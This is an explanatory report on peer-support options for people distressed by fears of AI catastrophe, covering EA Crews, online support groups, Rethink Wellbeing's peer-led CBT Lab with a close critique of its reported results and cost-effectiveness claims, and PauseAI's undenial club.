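Filmer's first three crews petered out. The early excitement faded, members stopped looking forward to meetings, and they dropped out one by one until he stopped organising. He then began setting an end date, which also made people more willing to join. Some later crews finished on good terms after six weeks, while in others the members had the energy to continue and began talking about sharing the organising. When he wrote, he had taken part in about ten case clinics. He said that everyone he had seen receive one found it new and profound, though this was his own impression as organiser, formed during the sessions.

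Crews suit some kinds of distress better than others. Filmer's list of problems included break-ups, imposter syndrome and fear of taking on too ambitious a project. The onboarding sheet from EA Crews adds status anxiety at conferences and the strain of leaving home to work in an EA hub. Neither mentions fear of an AI catastrophe, though members are free to bring it up. The examples resemble the top entries in Greenberg's table of difficulties, where work strain and self-doubt were far more common than fear of death. The sheet tells people not to share details of severe trauma, such as childhood abuse, because a crew is not a safe place for it. Losing even one member after the first session can also end a crew, because the organisers then have to find a replacement or disband the group.

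The templates have lasted longer than the crews. EA Crews was still online in June 2026, but its maintainers describe it as "less a concrete project" than something some EAs like to do, and they organise an occasional crew in their spare time. Anyone can copy the format without asking them. An organiser at the University of Chicago's EA group borrowed from microsolidarity for a career-planning programme. The organiser thought participants got something out of it, but felt the work was having less impact than hoped. The organiser also became more inclined to think that choosing the right participants was important.

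### Standing groups online

Larger groups have tried to offer the same thing without fixed meetings. The EA Peer Support group on Facebook is for informal support and lets members post anonymously. A member of EA's community health team put it on a list of resources some time after 2022, but the list has no figures for members or posts, and it is unclear whether people still use the group. Newcomers can check the dates of the latest posts before relying on it.

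A second group formed after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022 and EA lost a large source of funding. *Effective Peer Support Network in FTX crisis (Update)* (2022), by Rethink Wellbeing and the Mental Health Navigator, announced a table of volunteers whom anyone could contact for free and a workspace on the chat service Slack. People could join under a nickname, talk to a trained helper, or open a closed channel for a few members with the same problem. The community health list later described the Slack as not very active, as one would expect of a group built around a single crisis. The group somewhat resembles Filmer's first crews, which also had no planned end.

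Lack of training may not be a serious handicap in such groups. *The effects of digital peer support interventions on physical and mental health*, a meta-analysis, pooled the results of 73 studies of online peer support and mental health. On average, support improved mental health by about half a standard deviation, which the researchers call a large effect. Informal support that arose naturally helped more than formal support from trained peers. The studies were not about AI risk, and people who find their own supporters may differ from those whom a programme assigns to a trained supporter. The finding is some reason to take informal help seriously, but it doesn't apply to chat groups where nobody answers.

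### What people have only proposed

Most ideas for support inside AI safety organisations have not gone beyond a forum post. In August 2026 an AI safety writer suggested lightly facilitated circles where people in the field would meet regularly to support one another emotionally. The writer did not claim to know whether this would work, and pointed anyone who wanted to try it to the EA Infrastructure Fund and to a call for proposals from Coefficient Giving, a large funder. One reply recommended learning from Filmer. No one in the discussion described such a circle already running at an AI safety organisation, although colleagues could easily meet this way without announcing it.

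JamesN, who works on AI risk and policy, often speaks to people who are facing catastrophic scenarios in detail for the first time. In *Mental health support for those working on AI risks and policy?* he proposed three more formal kinds of support that he thought should exist but did not know of: therapy or resilience sessions built into fellowships, regular support within organisations, and free mental-health services for the field. He guessed, without giving a breakdown, that all three would cost about $300,000. Rethink Wellbeing's free CBT groups now provide part of the third.

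In his second proposal, JamesN wanted support staff to help newcomers rank the dangers, because some frightening scenarios would happen only if a great many things went wrong against everyone's normal incentives. Greenberg warned therapists against debating the evidence with clients who have already thought hard about it, but JamesN was thinking of people who have just met a dozen threat models at once and can't yet tell which to take seriously. A colleague who knows the subject could help with this ranking better than most therapists, but would have to be honest about the scenarios that remain likely.

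Support can also come from groups that people join for another reason. A commenter from a different safety-critical industry recalled working groups where staff from competing companies met regularly to compare how they were handling the same problems. Nobody called it peer support, but the commenter stopped feeling alone with a difficult safety issue. They asked whether AI safety had anything similar across organisations, and nobody in the thread answered. People who would never join a circle to talk about their feelings might still come to a technical meeting.

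Another commenter had enjoyed playing soccer in a park with AI safety people and suggested paying for them to join ordinary sports leagues, with a sign-up link sent round the offices. This might cost a few thousand dollars. It would suit the San Francisco Bay Area, where some people in the field work, eat and live with colleagues and find it hard to get away from the subject. Ten weeks of soccer would give them the same company with something else to talk about. For people elsewhere, who may have nobody nearby to play with, the commenter suggested only starting a local group or thinking about AI less often.

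## How the peer-led CBT course works

The CBT Lab is a peer-led online course that takes four to five hours a week for two months, and much of that time is homework. It is the most structured peer programme in EA and AI safety.

Rethink Wellbeing, the non-profit that runs the course, has been a Dutch foundation since February 2023. Its staff designed the course for "ambitious altruists", not specifically for people who fear AI. By "ambitious altruists" they mean people who work at EA organisations, earn money to donate, or are preparing for such a career. In a discussion under Rethink Wellbeing's *Boost your Mental Resilience to Grow your Impact* (2023), the programme manager, Sam Bernecker, expected the main themes to be perfectionism, high standards, low self-esteem and work-life balance. Rethink Wellbeing's *How the CBT Lab amplifies effective altruists' impact* (2024) does mention "existential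 dread", but after perfectionism and procrastination.

Rethink Wellbeing's advertising for the 2026 course quoted two people from AI safety who said it had helped them. A board member of AI Safety Quest, a volunteer group that helps people enter the field, said they had recovered some motivation. A doctoral student said they had learned to handle difficult emotions and had made a frightening career decision. Neither mentioned fear of AI, but staff chose the quotes, so they may not be representative.

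In 2023 a reader also objected to the advertising's repeated references to productivity, because many people in EA already feel that their wellbeing matters only if it makes them useful. Bernecker largely agreed but defended the references on the grounds that some people feel they don't deserve help for their own sake but will accept it if it benefits others, and that funders want to see a gain in output. Bernecker promised that the sessions would not push productivity and would give people a chance to work on the belief that they must be productive to be worth anything. That is a reasonable compromise, but the advertisement may still put off people who feel guilty about resting.

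### From application to the last meeting

The terms have changed a little every year. For the winter 2026–27 cohort, Rethink Wellbeing took applications until 5 October 2026 through a form that takes about 25 minutes to complete. Staff read the forms as they arrive, and early applicants have a better chance of getting a group that suits them. Accepted applicants pay a deposit, join an online community and do some reading before the first session.

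Staff then form the groups. In 2025, Rethink Wellbeing matched people by availability, life stage, values and preferences, and advertised groups of six to eight. Current groups have four to six peers. The criteria don't include the work people do, so someone who is anxious about AI may share a group with people who work on farm animals or global health. Those peers will probably understand guilt about unfinished work, but they may need the worry about AI explained.

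Staff try not to put colleagues in the same group, and in 2024 they let participants use an alias in the online community. A commenter on that year's announcement wrote that a stranger in the group may be a colleague or a funder in a few years. In a field as small as AI safety, that is a good reason to keep the most private matters for a therapist outside the field.

In a normal week, participants read part of a workbook, try out a technique at home and join a 90-minute video call. On the call, they discuss how the practice went, try the new technique together and help one another with any obstacles. Everyone also fills in a short form about their wellbeing and the session. In the first year, the form took less than five minutes. Participants complete longer questionnaires before, during and after the course to track symptoms such as anxiety and low mood.

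The group meets weekly for eight weeks. Members then practise on their own for three weeks and meet again in week 12 for a reunion. The nine sessions total 13.5 hours. Unlike members of Filmer's early crews, everyone knows the end date from the start, although three of the five groups in Rethink Wellbeing's first pilot tests chose to keep meeting.

Home practice is the course's weak point. Participants in 2024 rated several features of the course each week, and between weeks 2 and 6 all of them scored above 7 out of 10 except home practice, whose rating also declined over time. According to Rethink Wellbeing, participants were most often dissatisfied because the suggested practice took more work than they had expected. The staff have since cut the sessions from two hours to 90 minutes, but five hours a week is still a lot for someone who is burned out.

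### The methods

The CBT Lab combines standard CBT exercises with two later additions, mindfulness and acceptance and commitment therapy.

The oldest technique is noticing and testing thoughts. A person writes down what went through their mind just before they felt bad, then checks it against the evidence or tries a small experiment. Acceptance means letting a feeling be there without fighting it, and is used for feelings that no evidence will remove. Acting on one's values means choosing something that matters and doing a little of it, even if the fear has not gone. Mindfulness is practice in paying attention to the present, often to the breath, and noticing when the mind has wandered into worry.

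*6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* describes a case of the kind of worry these techniques would have to address. Bella, an anxious person, has become interested in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. She thinks it may be extremely dangerous, has no idea whether it is one year away or five, and believes there is nothing she can do. Her therapist treats the fear as irrational, which makes her more anxious.

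The exercise below illustrates how Bella might use the four techniques. It is not from the course workbook, and the details and numbers are invented.

1. Bella writes down what happened. On Tuesday evening she read about a new AI model, and then she searched for forecasts until two in the morning.
2. She writes out the thought behind the searching: "AGI could come any day, I have to find out when, and there is nothing I can do." She rates her anxiety at 8 out of 10.
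3. She separates the parts of the thought. The danger and the date are questions about the world, and she may be right to worry about them, so she leaves them alone. "I have to find out when" and "there is nothing I can do" are about her, and she can test both.
4. For three evenings she searches as usual, and for three she doesn't, and she notes her anxiety at bedtime. She also lists everything she could do about AI, however small, and finds four things.
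5. Some of the fear remains. She sits with it for five minutes, notices where she feels it in her body, and says to herself, "I am having the thought that there is no time left," without arguing.
6. She chooses two things she cares about and does them while still afraid. On Saturday she spends an hour on one item from her list and then has dinner with her sister.

At the next session, Bella would tell the group how it went. She might now only half believe that there is nothing she can do, even though her estimate of the danger hasn't changed. Used this way, CBT avoids the problem Greenberg described, because nobody disputes her view of the danger. But this depends on the third step, because if the group spent the session debating when AGI will arrive, she would only hear more forecasts.

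### The facilitators

In its 2025 application form for volunteer facilitators, Rethink Wellbeing asks for some experience of running groups and welcomes knowledge of CBT but doesn't require it. Therapists and coaches can also volunteer, and in 2024 psychology students led several groups as an internship.

To recruit facilitators for the 2024 course, Rethink Wellbeing staff read applications, interviewed promising candidates and had them do a short role-play. Those chosen spent about ten hours on training, reading the guide and setting up their group. During the course, facilitators spend four to six hours a week reading the same material as the participants, practising the same exercises, leading the session and reporting on it.

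Facilitators keep the session on course and make it comfortable for people to talk about themselves. They are not expected to teach, since the explanations are in the workbook. A clinical psychologist trains and oversees all the facilitators, who can also ask the staff and one another for advice. The training does not qualify these volunteers to diagnose anyone or treat a disorder.

Some evidence suggests that this division of labour can work. *Layperson-Supported, Web-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression in Older Adults*, a randomised trial, found that people without specialised mental-health skills could effectively support an online CBT programme. Part of the improvement came from the techniques, as participants learned to question their thoughts and became more active. But the participants were older adults with depression, so the trial does not show how well a volunteer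 would handle a group of young professionals who are afraid of AI. *Evaluating telehealth lifestyle therapy versus telehealth psychotherapy for reducing depression in adults* describes a more conventional group course, in which two psychologists, one of them provisionally registered, lead each group.

### Who gets a place

Rethink Wellbeing's *Applications Open* (2024) lists three conditions for joining. Applicants need enough English and social skill to manage in a group, a problem the staff are confident the course can help with, and some involvement in effective altruism or other signs of being "ambitiously altruistic". An anxious member of the public who has only read about AI might not meet the third condition.

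The conditions do not exclude anyone by diagnosis or specify where staff would refer someone too ill for a peer group. Staff can turn such a person away under the second condition. In 2023, they warned that they could reply only to people they accepted, so an applicant who needed clinical care might have heard nothing. A person with severe symptoms should see a doctor without waiting for a reply.

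During the course, the facilitator is most likely to notice that a member is getting worse. *Mental Wellbeing Program for Ambitious Altruists*, a listing on the main EA website with an AI-generated description, mentions "risk management" as part of the facilitators' training. It does not explain what a facilitator should do if a member talks about suicide, so applicants may want to ask.

In 2024 the staff did not invite about 30% of applicants because their "social scores" were too low. Research had linked low scores to treatment not working. Excluding them may be sensible for the groups, but some of those applicants were probably lonely and looking for company. Rethink Wellbeing proposed a separate course for them, the Social Lab, to teach skills such as making connections and managing conflict.

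### Other formats

In 2024 the staff also tried cheaper versions with less guidance. In Simple Support, participants worked through the material mostly alone, with online help on request and three large meetings of about 25 people over 16 weeks. Buddy Support added regular check-ins with one partner, for people who dislike groups or want someone to keep them to their plans. Across the two versions, 38% of participants dropped out, compared with 13% in the standard groups. Rethink Wellbeing decided not to spend donations on places in either version until it had better evidence that they were worth the money.

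The other alternative used Internal Family Systems (IFS), a therapy that treats the mind as a set of parts with conflicting beliefs and goals and tries to get them to cooperate. Rethink Wellbeing offered it because many applicants asked for it. Groups met weekly for six weeks and then three more times, working from Jay Earley's book *Self-Therapy*. They started with "protectors", the parts that shield a person from pain, then moved to "exiles", the parts that carry that pain.

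The staff were open about the weak evidence for IFS. There was no randomised trial of it, and the promising results from their own pilot came from six people. When they ran the course in 2024, most of the changes were small enough to be due to chance. If they offered it at all in 2025, they planned to offer it only to people who paid their own way.

Staff have since considered a version guided by a chatbot, and they would like to offer the course outside EA. In *Deliver mental-health outcomes similar to 1:1 psychotherapy*, Rengin Isik Akin, who succeeded Bernecker as programme manager, looked for two or three universities to test it with students in 2026.

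### Price and funders

The standard course cost $550 in 2024, with reduced or free places for people who could not afford it. In 2025 participants paid what they could, with no minimum. The winter 2026–27 course is free but requires a refundable deposit of $200, or less than $50 for people in lower-income countries or financial hardship.

Participants get the whole deposit back if they attend at least eight of the nine sessions and complete the surveys. This protects the rest of the group, since a few absences can spoil a session for five people. The rule is harder on someone whose depression makes them miss two meetings, and anyone who expects this can ask about exceptions before paying.

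Grants cover the course's costs. In 2022 it raised about $250,000 from donors including Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and a grant programme connected to Greenberg's Clearer Thinking. That money was due to run out at the end of January 2024, so the staff appealed for donations to keep the course going. The EA Infrastructure Fund now funds it.

### The cohort for AI safety workers

Rethink Wellbeing's operations lead told the AI safety writer who had suggested support circles in August 2026 that people in AI safety would be among the highest priorities for the next cohort. That cohort would tentatively start in early or mid-November. The staff had been adapting the course to the problems that people in EA and AI safety report most often, such as burnout and stress at work. They were also considering offering it to organisations as a staff benefit, if they could reach them.

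It is unclear whether the groups started in November as planned, or how many of their members work on AI safety. Applications were open to people "committed to doing a lot of good", and the call for applications listed the Center for AI Safety among past participants' employers. It also listed anxiety, low mood, perfectionism and procrastination among the problems the groups could help with, but did not list fear of AI.

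## What the CBT course's results show

People who finish the CBT Lab report less depression, better wellbeing and more productive working weeks than when they started. The gains were moderate and about the same size in each yearly cohort from 2023 to 2025. Nobody knows how much of the improvement the course caused, because Rethink Wellbeing has never followed a similar group who did not take it. All the outcome figures come from participants' questionnaire answers, and current or former staff contributed to every analysis.

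### How many people took part

More than 350 people applied in 2023. Rethink Wellbeing's first-year report gave results for 42 participants in seven groups, three of whom dropped out. But its advertisement for the 2024 course said it had served 55 people the year before. The staff have not explained the difference. Volunteer facilitators also take the course, which could account for six or seven of the extra 13. The staff seem to have used 55 for running totals, but the outcome results cover only the 42. EA Forum's *Rethink Wellbeing* (2024) gives a total of over 200 by October 2024, which fits 55 plus the roughly 150 people who joined that year, but not 42 plus 150.

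Of the about 150 people who took part in 2024, 59 joined the standard peer groups, and the rest chose a less guided version or the IFS-based one. The staff hoped for 150 to 200 people in the standard groups in 2025 but probably got between 105 and 120, judging by the three-year total of 218 given in *Effectiveness of “The CBT Lab”, a Guided Group-Based Self-Help Program* (Kuhlmeier, Bernecker and colleagues, 2026).

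Akin gave universities a different total in December 2025, saying that the results covered 160 participants. That may be the number who completed the surveys. Rethink Wellbeing wrote in a summer 2025 job notice, *Program Operations Contractor (part time)*, that it had helped over 300 people, but that figure covers all its programmes.

### What participants reported

Kuhlmeier and colleagues submitted their paper to a journal in June 2026. At least four of the seven authors have worked for Rethink Wellbeing. The researchers combined the questionnaires into three scores and compared each person's answers before the course with those in week 12. They measured the changes in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people differ from one another. By a common rule of thumb, a change of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

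Positive mental health rose by 0.59 to 0.70 standard deviations, depending on the year. Mental health burden, which covers symptoms such as anxiety and low mood, fell by 0.46 to 0.53, and productivity rose by 0.37 to 0.52. Rethink Wellbeing noted in 2023 that combining questionnaires makes changes look larger than they do on each one alone, because random errors partly cancel out.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
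|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of sessions attended | 83% | 81% | 90% |
| Depression score, before and after | 8.7 to 6.8 | 9.9 to 7.3 | 8.6 to 6.2 |
| Fall in anxiety score, in points | 1.81 | 1.17 | 2.05 |
| Reported gain in productive hours a week | 8.6 | 7.9 | about 8 |

The PHQ-8 depression questionnaire runs from 0 to 24, and clinicians usually read a score of 10 or more as a sign of at least moderate depression. The average participant began just below 10, at the top of the mild range, and ended well below it. Rethink Wellbeing, however, described the 2024 change as one from moderate to mild suffering.

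The results for anxiety are weaker. 2025 was the only year in which scores on the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire, fell enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. *How to increase EAs productive hours by up to 35%* (Inga, Drummond and SamB, 2023), an appeal for donations published in November 2023, still listed a 20% decrease in anxiety among that year's improvements.

Participants also rated their wellbeing about one point higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Rethink Wellbeing compares this with the gain from finding a partner (0.59 points) or a job (0.70). Those two figures come from studies that compared different people at one point in time, whereas the course's figure is a change over 12 weeks among people who signed up because they were struggling. The comparison therefore makes the course sound more effective than the data can show.

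In 2023, more than 90% of respondents said they would recommend the course. For 2024, Rethink Wellbeing reported that 85% were mostly or very satisfied, based on 104 answers, and that 84% would recommend it, based on 56. Staff asked the satisfaction question more than once, and the 104 answers came from at most 59 people. The 2024 outcome results cover 48 people, because eight others dropped out and three skipped the week-12 survey.

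In its 2026 announcement, Rethink Wellbeing said that 91% of the previous year's participants would recommend the course, that wellbeing had risen by 16%, and that symptoms of depression and anxiety had fallen by 20% to 30%. It also reported about eight extra working hours a week, about six of them "impactful", a term the announcement does not define. In December 2024, the staff had cut the eight hours by a quarter, to six, to allow for biased answers, so the "impactful" figure may be the same adjustment under a different name. The share of people who felt more committed to effective altruism (30%) also matches the 2024 figure. Either the two years' results were almost the same, or the staff reused some of the older numbers.

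### The registered trial

In June 2024 Rethink Wellbeing entered that year's courses in the US government's public registry of clinical trials as NCT06442072. The entry, Rethink Wellbeing's *Global Controlled Trial on Effects of an Online Self-Help Program*, lists four versions:

- CBT in groups of four to six, with nine sessions
- CBT with one partner, or "buddy", and nine one-to-one meetings
- CBT with only three meetings, in groups of up to 30
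- IFS in groups of four to six, with nine sessions

Every arm of the trial received some version of the programme. Participants chose their own version and knew which one they were getting. "Controlled" in the title means that the other three versions were compared with the standard course. A trial like this can suggest whether a cheaper version works about as well as the standard one, but it can't show whether any of them works better than waiting without treatment.

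The main outcomes were productivity, mental health burden and wellbeing, measured before the course and in weeks 8, 12 and 16. The staff also planned to track loneliness, self-esteem, the wish to do good, dropout and weekly engagement. They excluded applicants with low social scores and people in acute crisis, and applicants had to sign a statement that they were not in acute crisis. The results therefore don't show how the course would affect someone in a crisis.

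The trial is over, and Kuhlmeier and colleagues have reported the results for week 12. Its registry entry still lists it as "not yet recruiting", and nobody has updated the entry since June 2024. Syfrah (2024), a website that republishes registry data, automatically rates the trial "at risk" because it has passed its planned end date of December 2024. Kuhlmeier and colleagues compared 57 people in the standard CBT groups, 37 in the IFS groups and 43 in "CBT Mini", the name for the versions with less guidance.

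There was no reliable difference between the formats in burden, wellbeing or productivity after adjusting for people's starting scores. Attendance was lower in CBT Mini, where people went to 51% of their sessions, compared with 81% in the standard groups and 74% in the IFS groups.

The formats may still differ in how well they work. The statistics for depression and anxiety imply that only about 95 of the 137 people were in the final comparison, too few to detect a modest difference. The attendance figures support the staff's 2024 conclusion that the standard groups were worth the extra effort, but the comparison of outcomes neither supports nor contradicts it.

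In 2023, Rethink Wellbeing planned to run a randomised trial with about 150 people the following year, which would have provided stronger evidence. It explained in December 2024 that it had dropped the plan because potential supporters said it was enough to compare before-and-after results with those of ordinary therapy. The staff came to think a randomised trial would add little.

That may be a fair account of what those supporters wanted, but it did not answer the main question. The 2023 cohort would have been a good chance to do so. With 350 applicants for about 50 places, the staff could have chosen participants at random from the suitable applicants and sent the same surveys to those not chosen. This would have cost little, and the same number of people would have received help.

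### Why people might have improved anyway

Moods rise and fall, and people tend to apply for help when they feel worse than usual. Some of them would feel better 12 weeks later whatever they did, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean.

Suppose that a wellbeing score has a correlation of 0.7 with itself over 12 weeks, so that people who score low the first time usually score low again, but less so. If people join when they are one standard deviation below average, their expected score 12 weeks later is 0.7 × −1, or −0.7, which is a rise of 0.3 standard deviations from regression to the mean, without any help.

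A rise of 0.3 would make up about half of the reported gain in positive mental health and more than half of the gain in productivity. The comparison is rough, because scores may be spread differently among participants than in the wider population. The expected rise also depends heavily on the correlation: it is only 0.1 at a correlation of 0.9, but 0.5 at a correlation of 0.5, as large as some of the reported gains. People who have felt low for years are likely to improve less without the course than people who applied after one terrible month. Surveying applicants twice before the course begins would show how much they improve while they wait.

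Other things can raise the scores too. Some participants may start therapy or medication around the same time, or get the job they were anxious about. People who like their group may want it to look successful, and they know the staff will read their answers.

The missing answers have a modest effect on the average wellbeing gain. It would fall from one point to 0.8 if the 11 people absent from the 2024 results did not change at all, and to 0.6 if each of them got worse by a full point.

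In its call for the winter 2026–27 cohort, Rethink Wellbeing said that the figures are changes within the same people and "not causal estimates". It added that the gains look about as large as those from similar programmes in randomised trials. Its founder, Inga Grossmann, made much the same argument in 2023 when a reader asked how the course compared with eight weeks of therapy. She said that guided self-help does about as well as one-to-one CBT and that the course's gains looked like the average for both, but she was answering from memory and asked the reader to treat the answer with some caution. The reader then asked how she defined guided self-help and which papers she meant, and got no answer in the thread.

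Research on guided self-help gives good reason to expect some benefit from the course. Its techniques are standard, and lay helpers supported an online CBT programme effectively in the trial with older adults. The similarity between the course's gain and the effect found in trials is weaker evidence. Treated participants in a randomised trial also regress to the mean, but the researchers correct for this by subtracting the control group's improvement. Without that subtraction, a gain of 0.5 could come from an effective course or from a mediocre one whose participants joined at a low point.

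*Efficacy of a Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Online Self-Help Group for Depression*, which compared a CBT-based group with a CBT app, reports that few randomised trials have tested online self-help groups for depression, and that most of the earlier ones looked at groups without a structured programme.

### Eight more hours a week

Rethink Wellbeing has often described the productivity gain as an extra working day a week. The figure comes from the WPAI, a standard questionnaire on which people report how many hours they worked in the past seven days and how much their health interfered while they were working.

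In November 2023 a reader called the claimed gain of eight to nine hours a week "suspiciously high". Grossmann agreed that it was surprising and explained the calculation. Participants worked 23 hours a week before the course and 28 after it, a gain of five hours. They also rated their productivity as 13% less impaired, and 13% of 28 hours is 3.6 hours, for a total of 8.6. The organisation's report for that year gave the gain as "5-9" hours, and the lower figure matches the extra hours worked without the productivity adjustment.

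The extra day reported for 2024 combines 2.7 more hours worked with 5.2 hours from a 19% rise in self-rated productivity. About two thirds of it therefore depends on participants' own ratings, which may have risen because they felt better, even if they got no more done.

Even the hours worked could have changed for reasons unrelated to the course. Rethink Wellbeing opened applications in mid-July 2023 and published week-12 results on 22 November, so participants must have filled in the first survey by the end of August. Many people take a holiday then, and about a third of the course's participants have been students. Some of the five extra hours may be due to the end of the summer holidays.

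The staff argued that better moods were unlikely to have inflated the self-rated gain in productivity, because people in the versions with less guidance also felt better but did not report a significant gain. To be careful, the staff still reduced the gain by a quarter.

The check is sensible but too small to be conclusive. The analysis included only 27 people from those versions, and a real gain can easily fail to reach statistical significance in a group that size. Kuhlmeier and colleagues compared the formats directly and found no reliable difference in productivity.

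These doubts also apply to the larger totals. In December 2024 the staff estimated that the year's programmes had added as much working time as 13 full-time employees. They counted eight extra hours a week for each of 48 people in the standard groups and six for each of 24 people in the IFS groups, although the same update reported that the IFS course had no significant effect on productivity. Counting only the standard groups, at the staff's own cautious figure of six hours, reduces the total to about seven employees.

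### Lives saved per dollar

In 2023 Rethink Wellbeing asked whether its course could rival the top charities of GiveWell, an organisation that estimates how much good a donation does. The argument is that the course could make participants more productive, which would let them earn and donate more, or achieve more in a job that already helps others.

The 2024 version of the estimate starts from eight extra hours a week for 48 weeks. At typical US wages of $23 to $31 an hour, those hours are worth $8,900 to $12,100 per participant, about 20 times the full price of a place at the time ($550). The staff calculated that if one participant in ten gave that full amount to a GiveWell charity, ten places costing $5,500 in total would save two or three lives.

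The result depends mostly on two assumptions, the number of hours gained and how long the gain lasts. The table uses the lower wage.

| Weekly gain | How long it lasts | Extra hours | Value per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours, as published | 48 weeks | 384 | $8,900 |
| 6 hours, the staff's cautious figure | 48 weeks | 288 | $6,700 |
| 2.7 hours, counting only extra hours worked | 48 weeks | 130 | $3,000 |
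| 8 hours | 12 weeks | 96 | $2,200 |
| 2.7 hours | 12 weeks | 32 | $750 |
| 1.35 hours, if the course caused half of the extra hours | 12 weeks | 16 | $370 |

The donation argument works only if the one generous participant gains more than the $5,500 that the ten places cost. Otherwise a funder would save more lives by giving the money directly to the charity. At the lower wage, gaining that much takes about five extra hours a week for a year, and the gains in the last four rows of the table are too small.

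None of these estimates accounts for the time the course takes, which in 2024 was four to six hours a week for eight weeks, or 32 to 48 hours in total. Someone who gains 2.7 hours a week for 12 weeks gets back about 32 hours, which is at most the time they put in.

Nobody has shown that the gains last a year. The published results stop at week 12, when the gains had persisted and, in 2023, were slightly larger than at week 8. Grossmann said that year that the staff planned a follow-up after three to six months to see how quickly the effect declined, but the later reports include no results from one. In 2023 the staff valued a one-point rise in wellbeing as if it lasted one year. In December 2024 they credited each participant in the standard groups with about twice that benefit, which would require the same rise to last two years.

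The staff called the 2023 estimate a promising thought experiment rather than a highly certain prediction, and said that three senior researchers had checked the reasoning. In 2024 they also made more cautious assumptions about participants' extra time. They assumed that participants' work was half as cost-effective as a GiveWell charity's and that only half of the extra hours went to EA causes. That brought the estimate to one life saved for every $1,050 spent on course places.

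But these discounts don't change the two main assumptions. The estimate assumes that the course caused all of the before-and-after gain that remains after the deduction for biased answers, and that the gain lasts 18 months. If the course caused half of that gain and the effect lasted six months, the cost per life would be six times as high, or $6,300. The staff's range for GiveWell's top charities was $3,000 to $5,500.

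People deciding whether to apply don't need most of this, because the winter course is free and a moderate fall in depression is worth having even if it doesn't save other people's lives. The estimates matter to funders, who could spend the money on other things.

### The argument over selling it as productivity

Amber, the reader who objected in 2023 to the advertising's emphasis on productivity, based her objection on her own experience. She had come out of a mental-health crisis calmer and with more self-esteem than before, but could not say whether she had become more productive. Her recovery took so many turns that she would have given up if she had been focused on her impact.

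Another commenter, Jason, defended the emphasis. He argued that EA aims to help people impartially, so money meant for the world's worst problems should not go to comforts for its own members, and should fund a course for them only if it benefits others through their work. The programme manager, Sam Bernecker, then took up this argument in her reply. Jason found the argument uncomfortable to make, and warned against suggesting that anyone's wellbeing matters only as a means. He also thought there might be an exception for harm that people suffer because of their altruistic work, which might include worry about their impact.

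If Jason is right, a lot depends on the estimate of productive hours, which is one of the course's weakest results. His exception could be a sounder basis for funding places for people in AI safety, because it would require evidence only that the work distresses them and that the course helps.

In November 2023 another commenter, Lukas, asked whether participants might feel expected to become more productive, and whether the staff would still encourage someone with burnout to take generous time off. Grossmann replied by quoting Bernecker's earlier answer, which did not directly address time off. On the questionnaire, a burned-out person who wisely cut back from 50 hours a week to 40 would count as losing ten working hours, unless they rated those 40 as much more productive. People who joined a course that promised more productive hours may also be inclined to report an increase.

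### No measure of distress about AI

None of the published questionnaires includes a question about AI. The closest is the GAD-7, which has one question out of seven about feeling afraid, as if something awful might happen. Someone who fears an AI catastrophe might score high on it, but so might someone waiting for a medical result. The course's results are also least consistent for anxiety.

Rethink Wellbeing hasn't published separate results for people who work on AI safety, so the averages combine them with everyone else. The before-and-after averages also don't show how many people got worse, which an anxious applicant may well want to know.

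People whose worry about AI comes with low mood or exhaustion have some reason to hope the course could help, since the questionnaires cover both. The questionnaires don't measure whether the fear itself eases. To find out, staff could add two questions to the surveys for the cohort they have been adapting for AI safety workers: how often thoughts of an AI catastrophe upset people, and how much those thoughts interfere with sleep or work.

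## Support inside the movements to pause AI

Unlike the CBT Lab, the undenial club was a peer group solely about fear of an AI catastrophe. Its facilitator, Ori Nagel, scheduled video sessions around 2024 on PauseAI's server on Discord, a group-chat platform. The club was the closest thing in the pause movement to a regular meeting for emotional support. Today, the support distressed volunteers find in the movement is mostly company at events held for other purposes.

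### The undenial club

On the event site Meetup, the organiser described a monthly discussion about managing emotions in the face of existential risk. The organiser compared the forecasts of AI experts to a doctor telling a patient that their cancer is terminal. Like the patient, club members would have to take in the news, starting with denial, and then decide how to live. They would take the experts at their word and not debate timelines or who was right. Anyone could come, whether or not they campaigned.

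The rule against debate addresses a problem the web writer had when she posted about her fear on the EA Forum. In the club, she could have talked about being afraid without anyone correcting her numbers.

The comparison with terminal cancer is harder to defend, because the organiser quoted two very different forecasts. Yudkowsky tells people they are "walking dead", which resembles a terminal diagnosis. Geoffrey Hinton gave a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years. A patient given those odds of dying would face a serious risk but would probably survive. Someone who agrees with Hinton and still saves for retirement is not in denial. In a group that treats catastrophe as a prognosis, that person might come to believe the more frightening forecast, and the rule against debate would make it awkward to object.

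Nagel had trained in peer support with a mental-health association in San Francisco. The first online session was about denial, and people had to register on Meetup to get the link. Nagel also used Meetup to advertise an online session for sharing ways to cope emotionally. Meetup lists an in-person-only session in San Francisco as cancelled.

There are no public attendance figures or participant accounts. There is no sign that the club still meets, so anyone who finds a listing should check with Nagel first.

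### Scammell's talk

Chris Scammell, who co-compiled the 2023 collection of essays on coping, gave a talk about x-risk and wellbeing on the same server. He was coming out of three years as chief operating officer of Conjecture, an AI safety start-up, during which he had felt fear, grief, zeal and loneliness about AI. He now felt better and more capable than ever. In *Heaven, Hell, and Mechanics*, he wrote that he wished he'd had a map earlier and thought he had at least the start of one.

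He offered to talk about how to stay well in a world that seems to be crumbling, and how to make sense of the times when one doesn't. He also planned to cover attention control and "integration", by which he meant unifying the spiritual and the material. Unlike the compilation, the talk presented a single framework of his own, though he expected others to find their own way eventually.

The format depended on turnout. A few people would have a conversation, a larger group would hear a talk and ask questions, and a crowd would also split into small groups to discuss their own experiences. The event page lists 20 attendees, though that may be the number who signed up rather than the number who came. The event was a single evening, with no second session for anyone who felt worse a month later.

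### Looking for something permanent

Neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US is known to have a standing wellbeing channel, call or team. In February 2026, PauseAI had teams for national leadership, onboarding, small grants, Discord, communications, software and overall leadership, but none for wellbeing or peer support. Its Discord server had more than 1,500 members, some of whom may well support one another in private messages or in a channel that outsiders can't see. PauseAI also has a safeguarding protocol, but it is for emergencies and doesn't provide a regular place to talk.

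PauseAI invites new members to an online welcome meeting or a local social event. It also gives those who want to start immediately a list of actions, ranging from five minutes of sharing posts to five days a week of planning strategy. The welcome meeting is meant to help newcomers find a task, though it may also be a relief to someone who has never met another person with the same fear.

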